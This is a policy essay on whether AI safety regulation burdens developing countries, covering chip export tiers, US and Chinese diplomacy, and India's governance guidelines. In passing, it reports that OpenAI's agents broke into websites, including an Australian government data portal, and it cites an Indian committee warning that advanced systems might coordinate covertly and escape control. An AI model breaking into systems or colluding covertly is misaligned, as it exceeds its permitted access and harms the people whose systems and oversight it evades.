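Some people want frontier development itself to slow down, which would affect poorer countries even if none of their firms came near a threshold. Those countries would lose a lot if their use of AI is now limited by how capable the best models are, and less if it is limited by something else.

Most of the evidence points to barriers to AI adoption other than regulation. The World Bank reports that about a third of rural schools in Sub-Saharan Africa lack regular electricity, about two-thirds lack consistent internet access, and nearly nine in ten 10-year-olds in the region cannot read a simple text. Businesses say a lack of information and finance is the main reason they don't adopt AI or expand its use. Governments in developing countries cite skills, connectivity and data. In *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, an International Monetary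 Fund working paper, Imam and Temple (2026) recommend making AI cheaper to learn and implement in weaker economies, rather than focusing only on access.

Some of the most useful tools also need no frontier model. Rori, a mathematics tutor in Ghana, works by text message on basic phones. Students who used it for two half-hour sessions a week over eight months gained nearly a year of learning, at about $5 per student. Nuru, which diagnoses diseased leaves, runs offline on a phone and did better than agricultural advisers. In *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026), which announced a World Bank report, the Bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, said that developing economies "do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit. Where a tool disappointed, a better model would not necessarily have helped. A WhatsApp assistant in Kenya advised small businesses,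 and only those already doing well benefited, because they were better at choosing which advice to follow.

In the World Bank's most optimistic scenario, AI raises potential growth in developing countries from 4.1 to 4.9 per cent a year during the 2020s. If a rule delayed that whole gain by one year, incomes would be about 0.8 per cent lower than without it. Someone living on $1,000 a year would be about $8 a year worse off until the country caught up, which is a real loss for a poor person. Under these assumptions, that figure overstates the effect of slowing frontier AI development, because much of the gain would come from tools that already exist.

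*Will AI Growth Reach the Developing World?* (Björkegren, Lagakos and VanVuren, 2026), which the US National Bureau of Economic Research published in November, simulates how AI would affect incomes in rich and poor countries. Infobae's *Inteligencia Artificial* (2026) explains the paper's two main obstacles. Poorer countries have fewer of the skilled workers, institutions and equipment that make AI productive. And if the supply of AI services is limited, rich countries will put them to more profitable use and bid up the price, leaving poorer users unable to afford services that are technically open to them. In about half of the scenarios, the income gap between advanced and developing countries grows by at least 40 per cent.

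*Nerovnost není chudoba* ("Inequality is not poverty"), a column in the Czech business daily e15, reports that subsidising computing power for poorer economies is extremely inefficient in the model. The gap would keep widening even if rich countries gave away 5 per cent of their GDP every year. Only a faster spread of foreign technology, knowledge and management methods makes much difference. If so, a government that wants to help its people benefit from AI would do better to campaign for that spread than for a weaker testing law in California.

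A slower frontier wouldn't necessarily help poorer countries, even if it slowed the widening of the income gap. As the e15 column points out, poor people could fall further behind New York and still be better off than they would have been without AI. The effect on prices is also uncertain. Less training might free chips for people who want to use existing models, but it might also delay the efficient models that make AI cheap. According to Infobae, the price of AI at the level of GPT-3 fell a thousandfold in three years, while the same fall in the price of electricity took a century.

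The economist Tyler Cowen disputes the model's assumptions. According to e15, he gives the example that AI in the model makes legal services in Africa much cheaper but does nothing for farming. In reality, AI already improves rainfall forecasts and helps breeders develop hardier crops. If Cowen is right, poorer countries have more to gain from AI than the paper suggests, and so more to lose from delay. It is unclear how much of this depends on frontier models, because weather forecasting systems are mostly specialised models, which the frontier laws do not cover.

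Björkegren, one of the paper's authors, makes the best argument that slowing frontier AI would do harm. In *The intelligence is plenty but the workers are few*, he asks whether advanced AI will let poorer countries leapfrog human knowledge work or leave them behind. A chatbot that helps an accountant is of little use to a town without accountants. A system that could do all of the accounting might be worth far more there than in London, though the town would still need electricity and a way to pay for the system. Only further progress at the frontier would produce such a system. The shortage of skilled people makes current AI less useful in poorer countries, but it would then be the reason to want better AI soon.

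Rafael Proenca's *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI* (2026) instead emphasizes delays in adopting AI. Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, published it in August 2026. Proenca compares countries to cyclists thirty seconds apart. When the leader starts downhill, the same thirty seconds becomes a much longer stretch of road. Likewise, if advanced AI speeds up growth, a fixed delay in adopting it produces a growing gap in income. In the model, most of the loss comes from this delay, so shortening it would be worth a great deal. Proenca adds that poor countries get a relatively small boost from the first wave of AI that does mental work, and that exporting becomes harder for them. Coefficient Giving supports work on AI safety, so it has some interest in finding that the frontier is not the problem, though anyone can check the model.

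Slower progress could also spare some countries an economic shock. Murugan (2026), in *The Jagged Global Economy*, estimates how exposed jobs in 141 countries are to frontier AI, and finds Europe and Central Asia 50 per cent more exposed than Sub-Saharan Africa. Tajikistan's workers are less exposed than average, but money sent home from Russia equals 37 per cent of the country's GDP, and Russia is very exposed. A Tajik family could therefore lose income to AI that nobody in Tajikistan uses, and might benefit from a few more years before that happens.

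### The American chip tiers of January 2025

In its last week in office, the Biden administration issued a rule that did put the burden on countries by name. The US Commerce Department's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion sorted countries into three tiers for exports of advanced AI chips. The first tier contained the United States and 18 allies, which could buy chips with few restrictions. The third, which included China and Russia, could buy almost none. The second contained every other country, including Kenya, Indonesia, India and Brazil.

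A second-tier country could import about 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, unless its government or a particular buyer got better terms by accepting American security conditions. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips a year for each buyer did not count towards the limit. The rule also steered data centres towards rich countries. An American cloud company that wanted a general authorisation to build abroad had to keep at least three-quarters of its AI computing power in the first tier, and could put no more than 7 per cent in any single country outside it.

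The cap would hardly have affected the firm in Nairobi, which needs only 175 chip-hours, less than one eight-chip server can supply in a day. Even the small-order allowance of 1,700 chips was far more than the firm needed, since that many chips could carry out 10^25 operations in less than six months. The cap would instead have burdened governments and companies that wanted large data centres, and customers who would have had to rely on more distant ones.

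Even so, this is the clearest case in which the claim about who would bear the cost was correct. The limits depended on where a buyer was and applied to people who had done nothing dangerous. No country in Africa, Latin America, South Asia or South-East Asia was in the first tier. Switzerland, Israel and Poland were also in the second tier, so the division was not simply between rich and poor countries. The administration wanted both to keep powerful AI out of hostile hands, which is a safety aim of a kind, and to keep the United States ahead.

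The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the framework, two days before companies had to comply with most of it, so nobody can measure what it would have cost. The framework may still affect how governments receive the next proposal. An official whose country was in the second tier has reason to suspect that a rule presented as a safety measure will turn out to restrict who may buy chips.

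### Rules for which the claim holds

The cost claim is weakest against duties to test, disclose and report that apply only above a high threshold. Hardly anyone in a poorer country has such a duty, and the costs that suppliers pass on are likely to be small. The claim is stronger for a middle-income country that wants to train its own large models. Forty million dollars is a lot for a company in Nairobi but not for a national programme in a large economy, and a fixed threshold will cover more models as computation becomes cheaper. Such a country could reasonably ask for a threshold that legislators review, or for help with testing.

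The claim that a rule would hurt developing countries is true, or could easily be true, of export limits that sort buyers by country, bans on publishing the weights of models that small firms adapt, and licensing schemes that cover every product and require officials those countries don't have. It remains unsettled for a general slowdown in frontier AI development. Someone who expects advanced AI to do the work of the doctors and accountants those countries lack should worry more about delay than someone who expects the lack of electricity to be the first obstacle.

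A speaker who is wrong about who would bear the cost of a rule may still be honest, because thresholds are easy to miss in a law's definitions and they change. The bill New York's legislature passed in 2025 measured developers by their spending on computation, but the amended law uses revenue, so an official who read the bill could describe the law wrongly. A ministry may also expect a threshold to be lowered, or expect its own parliament to copy the law without one. The complaint about having no say in a rule does not depend on who bears its cost.

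How the speaker responds to a correction is more informative than the mistake. An analyst can send the ministry the definition and the arithmetic for a local firm, and ask which duty it had in mind. An official who was worried about local firms should be relieved, or should name the indirect cost that still worries them.

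## Comparing words with conduct in the United States and China

Some powerful governments say that safety rules will hurt poorer countries. An analyst can compare this claim with what each government did when it had a choice. Much of this conduct is public, including its UN votes, its spending, the rules it imposes on its own companies, and the treaties it lets other countries hold it to.

The United States and China are the obvious governments to check because both say they want developing countries to share in AI, and both have the money and influence to help them do so. Their companies also build nearly all frontier models, so each government has something to gain if a rule on those models fails.

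### What Kratsios argued in Delhi

Michael Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, set out the American position at length. Kratsios directs the White House's science and technology office, and he led the American delegation to the Delhi summit in February 2026. He told his audience that a focus on safety and "speculative risks" protects established companies and "isolates developing countries from full participation in the AI economy". The administration, he said, totally rejects global governance of AI. He also complained that too many international forums keep up an atmosphere of fear, and gave the UN's Global Dialogue as an example, although it would not hold its first session until July. (The UN had held a launch event the previous September, so he had something to go on.)

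The harm Kratsios claimed was the exclusion of developing countries from the AI economy, but he named no binding rule that had excluded anyone. As a remedy, he wanted governments to reject international rules and adopt American technology, which the United States would help them pay for. American companies would gain from this. By his figures, more than three-quarters of the billion people who use the leading American AI platforms already live outside the United States.

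The finance would help with the problem he described, but rejecting international rules would help much less. Later in the speech he said that expensive equipment and a shortage of technical skill hinder AI adoption in developing countries but not in richer ones. He is probably right, since the World Bank found much the same. But neither barrier comes from a safety rule, so his account gives little support to the claim that safety policy isolates these countries.

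The American AI Exports Program, which President Trump ordered in July 2025, promotes the sale of whole packages of American AI, from chips and data centres to models and applications. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes several schemes that the administration added to the program in Delhi. An outsider could check the main ones as follows.

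| Scheme | What it would do | Evidence that it had helped a poorer country |
|---|---|---|
| National Champions Initiative | Include partner countries' AI companies in American export packages | Contracts with those companies, and their share of the money |
| US Tech Prosperity Corps | Send volunteers to help public services use AI | Services that still run after the volunteers leave |
| New fund at the World Bank | Help countries overcome barriers to adopting AI | Money paid out, by country |
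| New programmes at American finance agencies | Help buyers pay for American equipment | Loans signed, their terms, and whether buyers could choose parts from elsewhere |

Nine months later, there seems to be no public count of what these schemes have delivered in poorer countries. A data centre usually takes longer than that to plan and build, so the lack of a count does not discredit the schemes. But until the money arrives, the offer is only a promise, and an analyst cannot treat it as evidence of sincerity.

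### The case for the American position

Kratsios's strongest argument is about delay. A government that tries to build its own chips, data centres and models before it relies on AI in schools and hospitals will probably spend many years and fail, and its people will have gone without AI in the meantime. Kratsios advised governments to adopt the best technology available now and let domestic companies develop alongside it. Consensus Drift's *What I Heard in Delhi About Sovereign AI*, a newsletter essay by someone who attended the summit, also argues that most countries cannot put off using AI until they are fully self-sufficient.

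The administration is also offering more than rented access. Kratsios promised infrastructure that a country would own and run within its borders, where its sensitive data would also stay. A health ministry might well prefer that to sending patients' records to a server in Virginia.

The case against global governance is also serious. A ministry in Nairobi can weigh the late arrival of a diagnostic tool against the mistakes it might make in Kenyan hospitals, and Kenyan voters can punish the ministry if it chooses badly. They have no such power over an international regulator. Complicated rules also favor large companies, which can afford lawyers, over the small ones a poorer country is likely to have. Kratsios compared AI with nuclear power, which he thinks could have brought abundance if people had not abandoned it for decades.

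These are good reasons for a poorer country not to copy a licensing scheme it cannot staff. They are weaker reasons to oppose tests of frontier models, because the laws requiring them apply only above thresholds that hardly any firm in a poorer country comes near. The nuclear comparison also supports a different conclusion from the one Kratsios drew, because the International Atomic Energy Agency provides both oversight and access. It inspects nuclear sites and helps poorer countries use nuclear techniques in medicine and farming.

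Consensus Drift questions how much ownership would mean in practice. A government that owned an American-built data centre would still need American chips to upgrade it, which American officials could refuse to license. The export packages must also meet security requirements approved by the United States. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have imported American equipment on a large scale while building up their own companies, but they can afford to do both. The countries that Kratsios described as short of money and skill probably can't. It is also unclear whether American companies want to hand over infrastructure, because the largest ones mostly earn money by renting access to it.

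Many governments seem to share these doubts. Consensus Drift counts about 130 government-backed projects to build sovereign AI outside the United States and China, up from roughly 50 in 2024, and a common aim is to reduce reliance on foreign technology. Kratsios offers American technology as a route to sovereignty, but many of his potential customers want sovereignty partly to protect themselves against the United States.

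### Votes, aid and chips

UN General Assembly resolution 79/325 (2025) created the Global Dialogue and a scientific panel on AI. In February 2026, the month of the Delhi summit, the Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the panel's 40 members, with only the United States and Paraguay against. American diplomats objected that the panel went beyond the UN's mandate, but it can only review evidence and cannot impose rules. The panel later reported the mistranslated antibiotics that Orembo cites, the kind of failure that people in poorer countries need somebody to look for.

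The US vote against the panel makes sense if the administration distrusts international bodies in general, since an advisory panel can later gain more power. The vote is hard to reconcile with concern for developing countries, because nearly all of those that voted supported the panel.

The United States also endorsed the Delhi declaration that month. This need not contradict what Kratsios said, because the declaration is voluntary and he was objecting to centralised control. But for the same reason, an observer can learn little from the endorsement.

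The aid cuts are more informative. In 2025 the administration dismantled USAID, the main American aid agency, after announcing that it had cancelled 83 per cent of the agency's programmes. The cuts ended most of Power Africa, a programme to expand the electricity supply that many African schools still lack. Consensus Drift finds it ironic that the new export schemes resemble the tools the administration had just dismantled, and argues that the disorderly closures damaged relationships the schemes will need. The administration could reply that loans for data centres will do more for growth than grants did, which might be true in Indonesia or Brazil but is less plausible where a data centre would compete with schools for power.

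Kratsios also said that AI governance "must be local", but in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Kratsios would presumably answer that by "local" he meant national, and that companies cannot follow fifty sets of rules. Many Americans who support regulation would agree with the second point. But his principle would then be about which government should decide, and he could not use it to show that safety rules are harmful.

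Chip policy is the closest test of Kratsios's words, because he raised it himself. He praised Trump for repealing the tiered chip-export framework, which he said had put partners such as India in a "supposed second tier". The repeal removed a limit on those countries' access to chips, but it also let American companies sell more of them, so a government that cared only about sales would have repealed it too.

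On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department announced that exporters would need a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The department wanted to stop Chinese companies from using the chips through data centres in other countries. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt. On this account, an American cloud company can ship chips to its own data centre in Jakarta without a licence, while an Indonesian company building one there can receive them only if the exporter gets a licence. The rule still allows licensed exports, and export controls on China would not work well if Chinese companies could rent the same chips abroad. But Kratsios had promised countries AI infrastructure of their own, and the exemption favours infrastructure that American companies own.

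American officials disagreed about chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that the Commerce Department was too slow to restrict certain exports to China, while Trump put off tougher limits before a meeting with Xi Jinping, China's president. Kratsios does not run the department, so we can use this record to judge the government as a whole, but not to determine whether he meant what he said.

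American conduct does not fit Kratsios's claim to be defending developing countries. The administration freely chose how to vote on the panel, to cut aid and how to write the chip rule, and none of those choices helped the countries he spoke for. Its conduct better fits his other claim, that nations should govern AI for themselves. This verdict would change if the Commerce Department routinely granted licences to Indonesian and Brazilian companies, so that they could build about as easily as American ones. Applicants would know whether it was doing so even if the department published nothing.

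### China's offer to developing countries

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. The text, which China (2025) later submitted to a UN commission on science and technology for development, gives equal weight to development and security and acknowledges that AI brings risks that are hard to foresee. It calls for developing countries to have a greater voice and opposes technological monopolies and exclusive groups. American export controls are the obvious target, though the initiative does not name them.

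In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build the capacity to use AI. More than 140 countries co-sponsored it, including the United States under President Biden. The resolution is nonbinding and covers only civilian AI. It calls for an open, non-discriminatory business environment, which would help China as well as poorer countries that want to buy technology. Four months earlier, China had co-sponsored an American resolution on safe AI, so each government was willing at the time to endorse the other's language.

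China's most substantial step came on 16 July 2026, when 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The next day, Xi presented it as an answer to the call of the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries* lists ten African signatories, twelve Asian ones including China, four from Latin America and three from Europe. No G7 country signed. Eight more states, including Vietnam, Tanzania and Togo, joined at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Mchunu's *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members* (2026), an independent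 journalist's account of a foreign ministry briefing, reports that by November WAICO had 38 founding members and China's legislature had ratified the agreement.

The agreement is a treaty, so its members have presumably accepted some duties, such as contributing to the organisation's costs, but probably none on safety. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026) gives its aims as international cooperation and the development of AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a regional communications body that includes Russia and several of its neighbours, lists the main functions as aligning technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software. Neither summary mentions a duty to test a model,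 report an incident or admit an inspector. Only the full text could settle the question, but China would surely have announced it if it had persuaded 28 other governments to accept binding safety duties.

The summaries also leave out the voting rules, which matter more than the number of members to the claim that members gain a voice. China is the only one of the 29 with leading frontier developers. If it can block any decision it dislikes, membership will give the others little influence over the companies whose models they use.

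Emrys Schoemaker, who directs the Global Digital Governance Lab in Geneva, thinks the American and Chinese offers both push poorer states towards choosing a patron. He says that Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on chips, computing power and critical minerals, is open only to politically aligned countries, while China appeals to the Global South in the language of inclusion. He would prefer that poorer states pool their resources and bargain together, though he admits that a $60 billion African AI fund announced in 2025 has so far paid out little. Kenya has avoided choosing, as it has joined WAICO and also belongs to the international group of AI safety institutes.

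Concern about Chinese companies renting chips in particular countries is a more likely explanation for the American chip rule than membership of WAICO. Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia were founding members and now need licences, but so does Singapore, which was not among the first 29 members, and the rule does not name Kenya or South Africa.

Chinese companies have probably done more for poorer countries' access to AI than Chinese diplomats have. DeepSeek charged $3.96 per million output tokens for its V4 Pro model in autumn 2026, while Anthropic charged $20 for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026). The newspaper is state-run and the models are not equally capable, but the price difference would matter to a small firm. Several Chinese developers also publish their models' weights, which the firm in Nairobi needs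 some developer to do. They have commercial reasons to publish them, since a company whose foreign customers distrust it, or which lacks the chips to serve them all, can still win users by letting them run the model themselves. Cheap open-weight models therefore help poorer countries, but they are weak evidence of anyone's motive.

### Strict rules at home and resistance abroad

China regulates AI at home more strictly than most countries. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to exclude content the state considers subversive. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

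Chinese officials are much less willing to accept limits from outside. China endorsed the voluntary Bletchley declaration but did not join the 27 countries that backed the Seoul ministerial statement six months later. The Chatham House analysts think China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to model weights.

The contrast does not prove bad faith, because a government can believe in regulation and still insist on regulating for itself. China has taken this position with its neighbours in the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional security group. Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* reproduces a text in which the members promise to respect national sovereignty and to balance development with security in international AI regulation. Kratsios said something very similar in Delhi, though his government would prefer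 to have no international AI regulation.

China's experience at home weakens one version of the objection, that checks on AI would cripple development. Chinese officials check AI services before the public can use them, and the country's industry still competes with America's. The officials could not easily argue that such checks would cripple development elsewhere, and they mostly complain about monopoly and exclusion instead.

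The domestic rules also don't protect people abroad, because they cover only services that companies offer to the public in mainland China. If a Chinese model gave dangerous medical advice in Zambia, a founding member of WAICO, those rules would not require its developer to tell anyone there.

### Amodei's proposal and the Chinese reply

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay urging AI companies to slow the growth of their models' abilities so that safety measures could keep up. According to NDTV Profit, he proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that leading developers coordinate on safety standards, and that governments cooperate internationally. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed him.

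In the essay, Amodei also asked the American government to prevent China from buying powerful AI chips or the machines for making them, and to act against smugglers and the remote use of data centres in other countries, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). He wanted the United States to keep its lead as well.

Chinese officials replied on the Monday. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering and confrontation would disrupt global AI governance, and called for the "open and inclusive development of AI for good and for all" (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*, 2026). The commerce ministry called the essay "further proof" that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony.

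The *Global Times* published more specific arguments from three Chinese researchers. Xiang Ligang pointed out that Amodei accepted that a slowdown would eventually need China's cooperation, yet wanted to restrict China's chips, computing power and models. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, who works on robotics in Shenzhen, said that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary business.

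The request for chip controls is a reason a Chinese official can reasonably suspect that the whole package is meant to hold China back. Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese developers are six months behind American ones and both improve at the same speed. If everyone slows to half speed, the gap between their models stays the same, but the Chinese developers now need a year to reach today's American level. If chip controls then halve Chinese speed again, they need two years, and the gap grows in the meantime.

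Amodei could answer with the same numbers. If American companies slowed to half speed while Chinese companies kept their pace, the six-month lead would be gone in a year. American companies would therefore have little reason to slow down, so someone who sincerely wanted a slowdown might see chip controls as the only way to get one. Amodei had also wanted the controls for some time. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that in January 2026 he wrote that there was "no reason to give a giant boost" to China's AI industry during what he considered a critical period. He evidently did not add the request in September just to make the slowdown more acceptable in Washington. But a suspicious reader could conclude that he was using the slowdown to argue for controls he already wanted.

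China's suspicion was reasonable, then, but that does not explain why its officials answered in the language of inclusion. A government that sincerely wanted everyone to benefit from AI would object to a plan that cut its own companies off from chips, but so would one that only wanted to catch up with the United States and thought inclusion sounded better. The reply is therefore almost no evidence of which motive China had.

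Guo's silence on the rest of the essay is slightly more informative. Outside evaluators in American companies would not harm China and might protect people everywhere, so he could have welcomed them while rejecting the chip controls. Xinhua's report of his remarks includes no mention of the evaluators. But a spokesperson at a daily briefing is not negotiating, and may not have had instructions to go further.

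China's commerce ministry was wrong to treat a chief executive's essay as American policy. In January the US Commerce Department had said it would consider some exports of advanced chips to China case by case, a looser policy than Amodei wanted. But two months after the essay, the department issued a rule against Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad, which he had asked for. There is no sign that the essay caused the rule, but the rule will not have made Chinese officials less suspicious. It also puts part of the burden on companies in Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil, so a Chinese complaint that American controls exclude other countries would be partly right, whatever its motive.

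### Talks since the September exchange

Less than two weeks after the argument over Amodei's essay, Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI. The two official accounts, described in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, agree on the substance but use different names for the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", while the Chinese foreign ministry kept calling it AI.

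In early November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Nine months earlier Kratsios had said focusing on safety isolates developing countries. The administration may have changed its mind during a year of serious AI incidents. Or it may never have objected much to safety work, only to doing it in forums where other countries could outvote it. Either way, a dialogue between two governments is compatible with Kratsios's rejection of global governance.

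When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they also agreed on "minimum guardrails", but the Chinese account of the meeting does not mention them, so the claim needs confirmation.

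The incident channel is also still vague. Two days before the meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither side had publicly said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told reporters that an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

Poorer countries have no part in these talks, although both governments claim to care about their interests. The case for small forums that Adan describes is strong here because warnings must be sent quickly. But an incident can also affect other countries. The websites that OpenAI's agents broke into earlier in the year included an Australian government data portal, and a message from Washington to Beijing would not have warned Australia. Neither government seems to have offered to pass warnings on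 to the countries affected, although doing so would take little effort.

An outside analyst cannot yet tell whether China's conduct fits its words about developing countries. China founded an organisation for them, sponsored a resolution on their behalf and voted for the UN's scientific panel, but none of this has required it to give up anything it wanted to keep. Its conduct is also hard to judge because Chinese officials settle most of their disagreements in private, whereas the verdict on the United States relies on recorded votes and published rules. China should get no credit for this secrecy, and "cannot tell" is not a better finding than "does not fit".

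A request from WAICO's own members could change the verdict. For example, Zambia or Kenya might propose that developers report serious incidents to every member country where people use their models, a duty that would fall mainly on Chinese companies. China's conduct would match its words if it accepted and enforced the duty, but not if it blocked the proposal or offered a training course instead.

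## India and the states that chose binding rules

An Indian minister who says that AI rules hurt developing countries is speaking about his own voters, while American and Chinese officials who say so are mostly speaking about other countries. Helping India grow is part of the minister's job, which makes his motive harder to judge. Almost any defense of poor Indians also benefits India, so an analyst cannot see what he would do if India had nothing to gain. Asking who within India gains from the government's position is more useful. Ministers talk about farmers and patients, and an analyst can check whether the policy mainly helps them or mainly helps domestic technology companies, foreign investors and the state itself.

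### The declaration India wrote

India organised its February 2026 summit around access to AI rather than the dangers of frontier models. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) describes an event that drew 300,000 people, whereas the first summit was closed and focused on risk. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant in India's technology ministry, said India was deliberately trying to democratise the summit. The Brookings commentators think the theme reflects a widespread wish to use AI and a fear that costs, regulations or badly suited systems will prevent it.

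The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) has seven themes, including access to computing, skills, science and energy. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "safety" or "risk". A short section on "secure and trusted AI" comes closest to the concerns of the first summit, recognising the importance of security and of voluntary measures led by industry.

But the declaration is no firmer about access. The signatories "take note of" a charter on spreading AI and agree that cheaper access matters. No government has to provide chips, models or money. If India had set safety aside to win real help for poorer countries, that help should appear in the text. India more likely wanted a text that both the United States and China would sign, as they did.

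Although the declaration is about inclusion, few of its endorsers are African. An Indian embassy's copy, which names 89 of the eventual 91 endorsers, lists all 27 EU members but only 12 of Africa's 54 states, and neither Nigeria nor South Africa. Some governments may have sent nobody with the authority to sign, so their absence doesn't show that they disagreed. Even so, the declaration can't be taken as the view of the Global South.

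Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes the week as strong on investment and weaker on binding commitments. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the technology minister, said India had secured more than $250 billion in infrastructure pledges, according to NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration*. Those pledges may not all lead to data centres, and any built in India could mostly serve customers abroad. Even so, the figure gives an idea of what India stood to lose by frightening investors.

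### Why India decided against a general AI law

Three months earlier, the technology ministry, MeitY, had explained in its *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) why it did not want a general AI law. A committee that the ministry appointed in July 2025 wrote the guidelines, and it thought existing laws could deal with many of AI's harms. For example, India's information technology and criminal laws already cover the use of deepfakes to impersonate people, and its data protection law covers training on personal data without consent.

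Where existing law has gaps, the committee wanted specific amendments. Indian law is meant to stop parents from learning the sex of a foetus, because some would abort a girl. An AI model that reads medical scans might reveal the sex anyway, so the committee recommended reviewing that law. A general AI law written elsewhere would probably miss this danger.

The committee also preferred to regulate uses of AI through each sector's regulator, such as the one for banking, and to leave the underlying technology alone. It noted that India has limited regulatory capacity and no lead regulator for new technologies. It also wanted growth, so it made "innovation over restraint" one of its seven principles and advised regulators to avoid compliance-heavy regimes. It recommended special schemes to encourage investment, arguing that private enterprise would flourish only once people saw India as a hub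 for AI.

A government using inclusion to hide its interest in investment would be unlikely to have published that last argument. The committee also makes little use of the objection that AI oversight is a rich-country agenda. Krishnan complains in the foreword that a few global players control computing power, data and models, and the committee suggests that other countries in the Global South could benefit from India's approach. But it mostly argues that India's circumstances call for different rules, and it doesn't accuse anyone of writing rules to keep India down. Kratsios dismissed frontier risks in Delhi, whereas the committee warns that advanced systems might coordinate covertly and cause a "disruptive loss of control".

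The guidelines are weak because nobody has to follow them. *India's New AI Governance Plan is Much Ado About Nothing* (Sinha, 2025) criticises them as a plan for industry to regulate itself, with little on who pays when something goes wrong. In a December statement, the Press Information Bureau (2025), the government's press office, claimed that the guidelines "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems". That was an exaggeration, because guidelines can't forbid anything. In February the government acknowledged in the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026) that India's voluntary frameworks are not legally enforceable.

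India also has an AI safety institute, which Vaishnaw announced in January 2025. The guidelines assign it research, draft standards and safety testing, and leave enforcement to sector regulators. A year after the guidelines came out, Mint's *AI governance* reported that the government was still working to make the institute operational. Over the same period, India increased its shared computing capacity from about 38,000 AI chips to more than 45,000. Aryan's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* reports that companies supply these chips to the national programme at nearly ₹115 an hour, or less than $1.50. That is a small fraction of Amazon's price for an H100, though the Indian programme includes other kinds of chip.

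India has spent substantial money on access to chips for its own researchers and start-ups, and has moved more slowly on safety testing. Buying chips is easier than hiring people who can test frontier models, so the difference doesn't prove that the government is indifferent to safety. But it would be easier to believe that the government values access and safety equally if its safety institute had a public record of testing.

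### The change of October 2026

At the Delhi launch of the World Bank's report on AI on 8 October 2026, Vaishnaw said the time had come to regulate AI. The ministry would publish a consultation paper within a month, according to Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month*. Krishnan pointed out that the Bank's advice to rely first on existing laws was much like India's earlier plan. But he said times had changed since the Bank wrote it, and people now described existential risks far more explicitly.

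Later that month, Vaishnaw said that the risks had crossed a "threshold". He wanted humans to control AI agents and be able to stop systems that go out of control. He still complained that what he called the European approach is to "swat" every innovation early. Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* notes that Krishnan had said as recently as December 2025 that the government was not planning such a law.

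The details are not settled. In early November officials were still deciding between separate rules for each sector and one general rule, according to Hindustan Times' *As it readies AI consultation paper, MeitY weighs sector-specific approach*. NDTV Profit's *AI Models May Need To Pass Tests Before Launch* reported on 16 November, from unnamed sources, that a draft law was nearly finished and might include separate safety requirements for the most powerful models. Vaishnaw had missed his own deadline for the consultation paper, which might appear in December. He has said industry will have to do most of the regulating, which could leave companies checking themselves.

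Vaishnaw, an Indian minister, named the nuclear industry, where countries agreed on common principles, as the template for international rules on AI. But India never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids the others to acquire them. Indian governments called this discriminatory, with some justification. Staying out also left India free to build its own weapons. After half a century of argument, it is still unclear which reason mattered more, and it could easily become just as unclear why a country rejects rules on AI.

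### Two readings of India's policy

On the charitable reading, India wanted AI to reach as many people as possible, judged that existing law was good enough, and changed its mind when the risks grew. The guidelines support this reading, because the committee rejected a separate law only on its "current assessment of risks" and said that some voluntary measures might later become mandatory. A sincere government should act this way, saying in advance what would change its mind and then changing it when that happens.

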